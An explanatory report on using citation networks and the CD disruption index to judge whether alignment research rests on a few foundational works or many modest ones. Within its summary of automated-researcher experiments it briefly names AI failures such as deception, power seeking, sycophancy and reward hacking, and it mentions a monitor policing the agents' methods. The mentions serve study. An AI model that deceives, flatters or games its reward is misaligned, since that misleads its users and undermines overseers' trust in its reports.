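# Disruption indices and citation networks as evidence on how alignment research advances

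## Two accounts of how alignment research advances, and what each predicts

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It ranges from mathematical work on idealised agents to experiments on current language models, which include trying new training methods, testing for deception and attempting to interpret a model's internal computations. The field is small and young, and its researchers disagree about how it advances.

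On the concentrated account, alignment progress depends on a few foundational contributions, and most other work matters only so far as it develops them. On the diffuse account, progress accumulates from many modest contributions, none of them indispensable. Sociologists have debated the same question about science as a whole since at least 1970, and much of their evidence comes from citations. Disruption indices measure whether later papers that cite a work also cite its predecessors. Concentration measures describe how unequally citations are distributed across papers, and graphs of intellectual descent trace chains of citation from a field's latest papers back to its earliest.

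### The arguments for each account

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks the difficulty of alignment lies in one "hard bit". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise very widely, that its alignment will not generalise equally well, and that this jump will break many of the system's earlier safety properties. He reviews the field's research proposals and concludes that current work neglects this difficulty. If he is right, many papers that improve the behaviour of present models could together contribute very little to solving alignment.

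Soares also argues that alignment researchers' efforts do not seem to combine. In his view, a newcomer with a strong vision tends to open a new direction and does little to speed up existing ones, so four times as many researchers will not finish the job in a quarter of the time. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post written as a post-mortem, is more pessimistic. It describes as "basically dead" the hope that alignment would settle on a shared set of problems and methods and then advance much faster. According to the post, the large majority of researchers instead went to the problems where results are easy to get, like a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

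These are mostly claims about what alignment *needs*. Someone can believe that the field needs a foundational insight and that nobody has had one yet, in which case past citations will not show it. The concentrated account has a historical version, that progress so far came through a few papers, and a prospective version, that the remaining progress will have to come that way. A citation network is direct evidence only about the historical version.

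The diffuse account draws on the history of deep learning, where almost all progress came from experiment, often through crude fixes and intuition, and theory contributed little. On this account, there is little reason to expect alignment to go differently. A commenter made a similar argument in reply to *PSA*, a forum post by two people in AI safety who claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The commenter said that developers had built highly capable AI without understanding intelligence, through trial and error and a narrow grasp of how language models work, and that alignment would advance in the same way. On this view, good research addresses narrow questions, such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is going off course. Another commenter, who thinks highly of foundational work, counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment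 research and called it a huge mistake to conclude that their incremental progress does not help.

Participants in the same thread also cited the history of science, with mixed results. A defender of tinkering claimed that since the eighteenth century nearly every major branch of science had grown out of trial and error, and that abstract theory came later. An opponent brought up general relativity: Einstein stated the equivalence principle in 1907, published his field equations in 1915 and predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but the LIGO observatory did not detect them until 2015. The defender called relativity the known exception. A third participant proposed a test: imagine that either theory or experiment becomes arbitrarily expensive, and ask whether the final product is still possible. He thought that engineers short of experiments could still have built the atomic bomb at perhaps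 10 to 100 times the cost, while engineers without theory could not have built it at any realistic price. But the bomb's designers also needed measured properties of nuclear reactions that nobody could derive from first principles.

The analogies settle less than the disputants hoped, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true of alignment. One commenter objected that someone would have to build a superintelligence before anyone could experiment on aligning it, and said he would rather pursue theory that probably fails than experiments that kill everyone. The diffuse account therefore holds only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, at least one step at a time.

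People also disagree about whether more researchers bring more progress. Those who want growth point out that only a few hundred people have worked on the problem, so slow progress so far is weak evidence of anything, and that more people will explore more directions. Sceptics reply that large groups push their members towards conformity, that newcomers need mentors and so join their mentors' projects, and that research groups have multiplied while nearly all of their agendas are more than five years old. A more innocent explanation for the old agendas is that joining one is easier than founding one, and early entrants had none to join. Both explanations would produce the same citation pattern, with many recent papers whose references lead back to a few early ones.

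### Why the answer matters for automated research

If many modest steps are enough to advance alignment research, AI agents that run experiments speed it up by making those steps easier. If progress depends on a few foundational ideas, the same agents help much less, unless they can produce such ideas themselves.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how much small, quick experiments can achieve. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training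 method, wrote it up as a short paper with at least five references, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. It then posted the score to a forum where the other agents could read the result and extend the code.

To score a method, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five public benchmarks. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. A monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used benchmark data, and a separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

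The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, where a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents: the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. That objection applies less to the difference in cost, which was about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for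 a human. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not.

The agents' choice of methods casts doubt on this apparent support for the diffuse account. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the proposals on sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a method that other researchers had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and most of these used the same published variant. When the experimenters removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each condition only once. To force the agents to be original, they also tried accepting only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. In a simulated audit, the resulting method did much better on power seeking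 and worse on sycophancy.

The agents made progress in hundreds of small trials that started from a handful of earlier papers. A citation network of their 1,601 short papers would probably look extremely concentrated, even though no single trial was indispensable. The two accounts can both be right, one about the trials and the other about the papers they started from.

The experiment does not settle the question for conceptual research. People had already named and defined each of the ten failures and built several benchmarks for it. The agents would have nothing to optimise if a failure were too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A more cautiously worded version of the study includes this restriction in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In the study's predecessor, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents also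 worked on a problem that humans had set: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers at it.

Such experiments leave out what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong. Examples are deciding what a laboratory result implies about a future system, combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and choosing which directions a field should pursue. In most sciences, they argue, later work corrects such misjudgements, as the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity eventually ended belief in the luminiferous aether. But in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous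 system before anyone finds the mistake.

Their argument bears on the diffuse account because accumulation is reassuring when different contributors make different mistakes. Copies of one model, with the same weights and training data, are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand modest papers from them may contain much less independent evidence than you would expect from their number.

### The older dispute: Newton and Ortega

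*Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970) sets out the two positions for science in general. The more popular view at the time was that great discoveries require the pedestrian research of many less distinguished and largely invisible scientists. The alternative is that relatively few scientists are responsible for scientific advance.

Two years later, in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named the popular view after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Ortega had written, in the translation printed in The Spectator (1972), that experimental science progressed largely through "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". (The label suits him poorly, since he also thought that geniuses create the framework within which such people can work.) Cole and Cole examined citations in physics and disagreed with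 the popular view. They concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest, and that even papers of minor significance draw disproportionately on eminent scientists. Their position is now called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, turned the two hypotheses into predictions about reference lists. If Newton's hypothesis is right, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited papers more often than middling papers do. If Ortega's is right, highly cited and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. They added a third option from earlier writers, the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, which holds that advances result from chance and that a paper's impact has no systematic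 relation to the impact of its references. Using citation counts to measure impact, they found that their data favoured Newton's hypothesis. They also considered the implications for funding, since a funder who accepts Newton's hypothesis will concentrate grants on an elite, while one who accepts Ortega's will spread them more widely.

The Newton and Ortega hypotheses closely match the concentrated and diffuse accounts of alignment research, except that the hypotheses are about people and the accounts are about contributions. A field could depend on five papers by five otherwise obscure authors, which would fit the concentrated account but count against the Newton hypothesis.

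### The basic terms, on five papers

A citation network is a graph whose nodes are documents and whose links run from each document to the ones it cites. Take five invented papers:

| Paper | Year | Cites | Later papers that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2017 | none of the others | B, C, D, E |
| B | 2019 | A | C |
| C | 2021 | A, B | D |
| D | 2023 | A, C | none |
| E | 2024 | A | none |

The documents that a paper cites are its references, so C has two references, A and B. D is a citing paper of C. Four of the network's six links end at A, so A is a hub, a document that receives a far larger share of citations than most others in the network. The chain from D to C to B to A is a line of descent. D cites C and one of C's references, a pattern that counts as consolidating in a disruption score. If D had cited C but neither of C's references, the pattern would count as disruptive. Both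 terms describe citation patterns, not quality.

The corpus is the set of documents that an analyst counts as part of the field, and the choice of corpus can determine the result. Suppose A is a general machine-learning paper, and the analyst leaves it out because it is not about alignment. Four papers remain, with two links, from C to B and from D to C, and E connects to nothing. Without A as its hub, a literature that seemed to rest on one foundational paper looks like a short series of modest steps.

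### A third possibility, and the predictions

Suppose instead that A stays in the corpus and is a benchmark. The later papers cite it because they tested their models on it, and perhaps none of them took an idea from it. Alignment has many documents like this. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers relied on MASK (a test for deception), HarmBench (a collection of harmful requests) and Petri (a tool that simulates conversations to draw out bad behaviour). Later papers that use these tools will normally cite them. Datasets and open models are cited for the same reason, and surveys are cited because an author can reference one survey instead of many separate papers.

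Hubs of this sort may still be important. The automated experiments could not have run without benchmarks, and in that sense the benchmark builders contributed more than most theorists. But these hubs are not the foundational insights that the concentrated account describes, and a field with shared tools and thoroughly scattered ideas would have them too. The only way to tell which kind of hub a network contains is to read the hubs, or at least sort them by type.

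Each possibility leads to different expectations about the network, though a single pattern can fit more than one column.

| Measure | Concentrated account | Diffuse account | Hubs are tools, datasets and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption scores | A few papers score well above zero, because later work cites them without their references. Most papers score near or below zero. | Most papers score near or below zero, and no small group stands apart. | Some hubs score above zero, because users cite a tool and ignore what its makers cited. |
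| Citation concentration | A few papers of ideas or methods take a large share of all citations, and highly cited papers draw on them most. | Citations spread more evenly, and highly cited papers cite modest work about as often as other papers do. | A few documents take a large share, but most of them are benchmarks, datasets, models or surveys. |
| Lines of descent | Most chains from recent papers to early ones pass through the same few papers, and removing those papers breaks the chains. | Many parallel chains exist, and removing any one paper leaves most of them intact. | Many chains pass through the tools, but the links record use. Removing the tools leaves the descent of ideas much as it was. |

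## Choosing the documents and building the citation network

An analyst can test these predictions only on a definite set of documents, and nobody keeps an official list of alignment research. Building the network takes six steps:

1. Write down what counts as alignment research, and rule on the borderline cases in advance. A paper on images altered to fool a classifier is one such case, and a paper on AI policy is another.
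2. Collect candidates from several sources, including many that will turn out not to belong.
3. Filter the candidates against the definition, and keep a record of every removal.
4. Extract the references of each remaining document. For a forum post, these are its hyperlinks.
5. Match every reference to the document it refers to, and merge different versions of the same work.
6. Draw a random sample of documents, compare their references by hand with their links in the network, and count the missing and false links.

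The audit should also check the corpus against a list of documents that belong in it, compiled by someone who did not build the corpus. Checking only the documents already included cannot reveal which ones are missing.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

Analysts have drawn the boundary of the field very differently. Two studies of co-authorship used corpora of 200 and 6,442 papers. The method that takes the least work is a keyword search. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for terms such as "AI safety", "adversarial examples" and "interpretability", and adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of results looked relevant. But the journal with the most technical papers in their results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and the most frequent index terms included decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738).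 Few alignment researchers would consider these topics part of their field. The 90% relevance rate also depends on how broadly the checker defines relevance, and it doesn't measure how many relevant papers the query missed.

Keyword searches also return papers that use the word in another sense. The shallow review of technical AI safety is an annual catalogue of the field's research. For the 2025 edition, *Methodology* reports that a search of preprints for "alignment" returned papers about indexing sequences, which had to be removed. The search also misses relevant papers that use another word, such as "steerability".

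Because a classifier learns from documents that people have already sorted, it can find papers that use terms nobody thought to search for. But it will also tend to reject papers on topics that those documents rarely cover.

Expert reading lists contain few irrelevant papers, but they go out of date quickly and favour work that the compilers already knew. This matters when comparing the two accounts, because a list of well-known papers leaves out much of the modest work that the diffuse account is about.

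The last method, expansion along citations, starts from a few seed papers and adds the works they cite and the works that cite them. It needs no keywords and can cross disciplines. However, it selects documents by the same links the analyst wants to measure. Every document enters through its connection to the seeds, so the seeds will look central whether or not the field depends on them. A group of researchers who never cite the seeds will not appear.

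### Papers and forum posts in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used reading lists, a classifier and one step of citation expansion to collect alignment research. They started from a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches, which gave them 707 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They also downloaded 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where many alignment researchers publish. The full dataset includes blogs, books, transcripts and wiki entries, but the main analysis covers only the arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts. Output on these two platforms grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to over 400 between 2017 and 2022. These figures predate the release of ChatGPT, but they remain the best illustration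 of how much alignment research is published outside ordinary papers.

To divide the field into subjects, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model that converts a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers so that similar texts receive similar numbers. For posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. They then sorted the articles into five groups with a standard clustering algorithm and chose a name for each group by looking at its most prolific authors and most common words.

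| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Main outlet | Five most prolific authors, share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and reward | arXiv | at most 29% |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Alignment Forum | at most 45% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv | at most 13% |
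| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions | Alignment Forum | at most 18% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them | Alignment Forum | at most 25% |

The shares in the last column follow from the author counts that Kirchner and colleagues published. They are upper limits because an article by two of the five authors counts twice. (The cluster sizes are approximate too, since they add up to 3,201 and the two sources together held 2,845 articles.)

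The alignment foundations cluster is the largest and contains most of the field's early work. Its authors published mainly on the forum. It also had the most unequal distribution of articles per researcher, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same number and approaches 1 when one person writes them all. This coefficient measures output rather than influence, so it is not enough to support the concentrated account. Someone who writes 150 posts may have less influence than someone who writes one.

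Kirchner and colleagues also concluded that alignment foundations was poorly connected to applied work. They inferred this from a two-dimensional map of the texts, on which the foundations cluster lay apart from the applied ones, not from citations between the clusters. Forum posts and abstracts differ in style, and the researchers acknowledged that differences in format could distort the map. A count of citations between the clusters might show the same gap, but it still needs to be done.

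The number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The apparent fall occurred because most of the reading lists dated from 2020 or earlier. To find the missing papers, the team trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers they cited. On papers held back from training, it scored 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It also rejected quantum physics papers reliably and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

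The researchers then ran it on arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and kept the papers that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as people had selected. With these papers included, the apparent decline became rapid growth. They also seemed to fill some of the space on the map between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so the foundations cluster had looked isolated partly because the first corpus left them out.

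A classifier trained this way learns to exclude potential hubs, which is a drawback for citation analysis. Its negative examples are papers that alignment researchers cite but that the compilers did not count as alignment. These include general machine-learning papers on which the field may depend.

### Other corpora, before and since

A few months earlier, Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, had used citations to draw the boundary. They used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by the citations between them. They found 42 groups in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading titles they kept 13, and after checking random samples they kept the eight in which at least 40% of papers looked relevant.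 These eight groups held 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

Because this method includes or excludes whole clusters, it brings in irrelevant papers along with relevant ones. The estimates of relevance are also unstable, with one cluster rated 81% relevant in the main text and 56% in an appendix. An update reorganised the map before the study came out, so the original clusters no longer exist in the same form. Anyone who uses such clusters should save the list of papers.

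The selection rules also determined which works looked foundational. In the eight groups Toner and Acharya kept, the most cited works included two early papers on adversarial examples, a paper on visualising image-recognition networks and a survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. They left out a ninth group of 1,268 papers, on AI risk and the future of AI, because it was not mainly technical. Its most cited works did not overlap with those of the other eight. They were Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

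Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed mainly peer-reviewed work. In November 2023 they searched two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for AI terms combined with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential seed papers added another 117. They read through these and kept 383, the largest share of which dealt with noise and outliers in data. They acknowledge that their corpus leaves out the forums and most preprints. It is a reasonable sample of AI safety research as the term is used in journals and conferences, but a poor one for testing claims about the research that Soares and his critics argue over.

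The 2025 shallow review comes closer to the field as its members see it. According to *Methodology*, the team collected over 3,000 links covering the year to 30 November 2025. They gathered keyword matches on arXiv, all papers by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and posts about AI on LessWrong, the larger public forum to which the Alignment Forum is attached. A language model first sorted the links, with systematic omissions, and people then checked and reclassified the remaining ones.

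The review includes between 700 and 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributes the rise to both growth and a more thorough search, and estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase probably comes from the search. In citation data, too, a wider search can easily look like a sudden increase in small contributions.

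The review replaced the five clusters of 2022 with about 70 research agendas, which people defined by hand after automated clustering gave poor results. It includes both papers and posts, which makes it a better starting point than the older corpora. But it covers only technical work from a single year, so it lacks most of the earlier work that its documents build on. An analyst would need to combine it with the 2023 and 2024 editions and older bibliographies, then add the earlier works that these sources cite.

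### How completely the databases record references

After choosing the documents, the analyst needs each one's references. The obvious free sources are OpenAlex, an open database run by a nonprofit; Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI; and Google Scholar.

OpenAlex builds citation links from each work's reference list, according to its help page *Citations*. It takes the list from a source such as Crossref, a registry where publishers submit details of their articles, and can also extract references from open-access PDFs. It then matches each reference to a work in its database, preferably by DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) and otherwise by details such as the title. It drops references to works not in its database.

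Van Eck and Waltman point out in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* that arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, not Crossref. Crossref's reference lists therefore cover the journal or conference version of a paper, if one exists, but not the arXiv version, for which OpenAlex probably has to rely on the PDF.

Most records in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar have no references, but many of these records are not research papers. OpenAlex holds over 1.7 million library guides, for example, and an editorial often has no references to record. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 64% of OpenAlex's 271.3 million records had no references. For Semantic Scholar, *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) gives 59.1%, which fell only to 56.1% after its authors added the links that OpenAlex had and Semantic Scholar lacked.

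Comparing databases on the same papers is more informative. Borrego and Urbano cite a study of 16.8 million recent publications in which OpenAlex had about a fifth fewer references than Web of Science (586 million against 725 million). An earlier version of that comparison, *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024), found that OpenAlex does about as well as its commercial rivals on references to works that it indexes. Much of the shortfall is therefore in references to works OpenAlex doesn't index, which for alignment research include forum posts.

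None of these figures is specific to arXiv. The closest is from Miura (2025), who reported on a mailing list that OpenAlex was missing about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021. This is one user's calculation, and nobody appears to have checked it, but it covers the years when many candidates for a foundational alignment paper appeared.

The figure may also be out of date, because OpenAlex released a rewritten database in the same month. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that its records for 2018 to 2024 from repositories such as preprint servers had risen from 7.1 million to 45.4 million. References also increased, by 15% for one large engineering publisher, but Haupka checked references only for journal articles.

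Extracting the references directly from the papers does not solve the problem, because each reference must still be matched to a record of the work it cites. Saier, Krause and Färber (2023) took 63.4 million references from the source files of 1.9 million arXiv papers and could link only 44.4% of them to a record in OpenAlex. The rate was 31.1% for an older dataset connected with Semantic Scholar, on a comparable set of papers. It was 69.4% for a version of that dataset built from PDFs, but on a different selection of papers.

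Strict matching prevents false links but also misses some true ones. *The backbone of science* (2026), which builds on the data of Saier and colleagues, accepts a link only if both the title and the year match exactly. A reference that gives the year of the conference version would not match a preprint from a different year, so the study also maps published papers to their preprints.

Google Scholar indexes the full text of academic documents across the web. Borrego and Urbano note that it covers more than the traditional databases but has less quality control. Juric and colleagues found its results uneven and hard to explore. Google Scholar is useful for checking the citations of a few dozen papers by hand, but poorly suited to building a whole network.

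Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Alignment Forum posts any of the three services indexes. Posts do not normally have DOIs, so OpenAlex is unlikely to receive them from Crossref or DataCite, and it would drop every reference to a post it did not receive. The loss could be considerable, since ten of the 54 references in Kirchner and colleagues' own paper are to posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the related Effective Altruism Forum. Before relying on a database, an analyst should search it for twenty well-known posts and check the references it lists for perhaps fifty alignment preprints against those in the PDFs.

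*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* finds that OpenAlex lacks references more often for articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals. A paper with no recorded references cannot link later papers to earlier work. If the same pattern holds in alignment research, citation chains will run through prestigious papers more often than they should, which would bias the evidence towards the concentrated account.

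### Turning hyperlinks into citation links

Since the databases are unlikely to cover forum posts, the analyst has to build that part of the network. The first step is to download each post with its date and author, and extract every web address from the body, leaving out menus, comments and the "previous" and "next" buttons of a series. The analyst then converts each address to a standard form, because the same document can have several addresses. A post can appear on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum and on GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer from which Kirchner and colleagues downloaded their posts, and a link to an arXiv paper may lead to its abstract, its PDF or a particular version. Finally, the analyst discards links to documents outside the corpus and counts repeated links from one post to the same document once.

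LessWrong also displays backlinks, the posts that link to a given post. *Methodology* mentions that the shallow review's team used these to look for critiques. Backlinks are also a convenient check on the scraped data.

Citations from papers to forum posts need separate treatment. The dataset of Saier and colleagues keeps the web addresses embedded in each reference, so an analyst can search them for forum addresses and recover citations that OpenAlex would drop. If a reference gives only an author and title, the analyst has to match it by title.

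A hyperlink resembles a citation but is weaker evidence of influence. Researchers may also cite papers out of habit or politeness, but reviewers and convention push them to acknowledge the work they build on. Forum writers, who aren't expected to do this, may link to a definition, a joke, an event or their own earlier post. They may also use a familiar idea without linking to its source because regular readers know where it came from. Hyperlinks can therefore overstate the influence of a handy explanation and understate that of a widely known idea. Reading the sentences around a few hundred sampled links would show how many credit work that the post builds on.

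Tracing lines of descent depends on citations pointing to older documents, as they almost always do. But an author can edit a post years later to add a link to a newer one, which can create a loop where each post appears to descend from the other. The usual remedy is to delete any link to a later document, though this also removes some legitimate citations of work the author had seen in draft.

### How the corpus can decide the answer

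Suppose an analyst in 2022 had tested the concentrated account on the material that Kirchner and colleagues collected, but had used only the arXiv papers because their references are easier to obtain. Most of her sample would have been research on agent and tool alignment. In tool alignment, the five most prolific authors wrote at most 13% of the articles and large teams are common, so the field would have looked to her like the work of many people.

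The other analyst uses only posts from the Alignment Forum. In that sample, alignment foundations is a major part of the field, and five authors wrote up to 45% of that cluster. Almost all posts have one author or a small team, and many refer to a shared set of concepts from earlier posts. The field therefore appears to depend on a few people and their ideas.

Neither analyst has computed a disruption score or traced a line of descent, but the first has nearly ruled out the concentrated account, at least in the form Soares and like-minded researchers would defend. Her corpus lacks most of the conceptual work they consider most important, so that work cannot become a hub in her network. The second analyst has left out most of the experimental papers that would support the diffuse account.

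A combined corpus is better but not neutral, since the ratio of posts to papers affects every average. In 2022 the hand-picked set had three posts for every paper, and after the classifier added 4,621 papers, the corpus had more than two papers for every post. It is safest to define the corpus before computing any scores, then report each measure for the papers, the posts and both together. If a result changes sign between them, it depends on which documents were included and is not yet evidence of how alignment research advances.

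## Computing the CD index

Once the network exists, an analyst can give each document in it a disruption score. The most widely used score is the consolidation-disruption index, or CD index, which runs from -1 to 1. A document's score is positive when more later documents cite it without citing any of its references than cite it along with at least one of them, and negative when fewer do.

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017) to study patents. A first version, called "disruptiveness", had appeared in their 2012 working paper, *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*. They wanted to know whether later inventors use an invention alongside older technology or instead of it, which citation counts do not show. Patents suited this purpose because applicants must cite relevant earlier inventions and examiners check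 the list.

Wu, Wang and Evans first applied the index to research papers in 2019. They scored more than 24 million papers, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025).

### The formula

To score a focal paper, the analyst lists its references and finds every later paper that cites the focal paper, any of its references, or both. These later papers fall into three groups:

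- N_F is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

CD = (N_F - N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

In other words, each later paper counts as +1, -1 or 0, depending on its group, and the index is the average.

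In an invented example, a focal paper has ten references and 50 later papers cite it. Of those, 30 cite none of its references (N_F) and 20 cite at least one (N_B). Another 50 papers cite some of the references but not the focal paper (N_R). The index is (30 - 20) / (30 + 20 + 50) = 0.10, so the paper is slightly disruptive.

Funk and Owen-Smith reasoned that if an invention breaks with earlier technology, later inventors will cite it and stop citing its predecessors, which raises N_F. If it improves on earlier technology, they will cite both, which raises N_B. N_R moderates the score, since a paper has hardly displaced its predecessors if many people still cite them but not it. If N_R in the example were 150 instead of 50, the score would fall to 0.05.

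But a larger N_R raises the scores of consolidating papers, as Leibel and Bornmann (2023) point out in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* Swapping the first two counts, so that N_F = 20 and N_B = 30, gives a score of -0.10. If N_R then rises to 150, the score becomes -0.05. The paper now looks less consolidating only because another hundred papers cited its references without citing it.

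### Scores of 1, -1 and 0

A paper scores 1 when every later paper in the calculation cites it and none cites its references. It scores -1 when every later paper cites both it and at least one of its references. Real documents seldom reach either extreme, but two of the patents Funk and Owen-Smith studied come close. One covers a method for inserting foreign DNA into cells and became a foundation of the biotechnology industry. By 2010, 338 later patents had cited it but none of its references, one had cited both, and 14 had cited only its references, which gives (338 - 1) / (338 + 1 + 14) = 0.95. The other covers a soybean that Monsanto engineered to tolerate the company's own herbicide. All 150 patents that cited it also cited at least one of its references, and it scored -0.85.

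A score of 1 can also be an artefact. The patents on the scanning tunnelling microscope and on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, both scored exactly 1. Both inventions were major breakthroughs, but neither patent cited any earlier patent, so N_B and N_R were zero by definition and a single citation would have been enough for a score of 1.

Scores near zero are harder to interpret, because they can arise in several ways:

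- The two kinds of citing paper balance, as with N_F = 25 and N_B = 25.
- The references are so widely cited that N_R swamps the other counts. With N_F = 40, N_B = 0 and N_R = 9,960, the score is 0.004, although nobody who cited the paper also cited its references.
- Nobody has cited the focal paper yet, but people still cite its references.
- Nobody has cited either. The index is then undefined, which happened to 2.8% of Funk and Owen-Smith's 2.9 million patents over five years. In the 2012 version they had set the score of such isolated patents to zero.

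In one of their examples, a patent on recovering gas from shale scored 0.00 after five years because it had no citations, although it had 195 by 2010. In another, a patent on foamed cement for wells scored -0.01 with 51 citations. An analyst who saw only the scores would think the two inventions were similar.

One remedy is to report separate scores for disruption and consolidation, dividing N_F and N_B each by the sum of all three counts. In the running example, these scores are 0.30 and 0.20. Leibel and Bornmann's review shows why the separate scores are useful by comparing a paper with N_F = 10, N_B = 10 and N_R = 100 to one with N_F = 10, N_B = 100 and N_R = 10. The CD index is 0 for the first and -0.75 for the second because the second has more consolidating citations, but their disruption shares are identical, at 0.083.

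### Choosing the citation window

The three counts grow for as long as people keep publishing, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff. Funk and Owen-Smith mostly used five years, because annual citations to most patents peak within that time. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) also uses five years, for both papers and patents.

A fixed window gives older and newer papers the same time to collect citations, but the resulting score can be misleading for work that takes longer to catch on. The patent on PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's ranking of web pages, scored 0.16 after five years and 0.37 by 2010, nine years after it was granted. At first, most later patents cited its predecessors but not the PageRank patent itself. The DNA patent rose from 0.70 after five years to 0.95.

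A "five-year window" can also mean different things. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, count citations from the year of publication to the end of the fifth year after it, which gives a paper published in January almost a year longer than one published in December.

As of October 2026, no paper published since late 2021 has had five full years to collect citations, so a strict five-year window excludes all research on the language models released since then. A two-year window would include much of that research, but it would mostly record the first reactions to each paper.

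### Changing the formula

The three main variants of the index change N_R, N_B or the weight given to citations. To compare them on the running example, suppose that of the 20 papers in N_B, 12 cite one or two of the focal paper's ten references, 5 cite three or four, and 3 cite five.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | (30 - 20) / (30 + 20 + 50) | 0.10 |
| No-k variant | (30 - 20) / (30 + 20) | 0.20 |
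| DI_l with l = 3 | (30 - 8) / (30 + 8 + 50) | 0.25 |
| DI_l with l = 5 | (30 - 3) / (30 + 3 + 50) | 0.33 |
| mCD | 50 × 0.10 | 5.0 |

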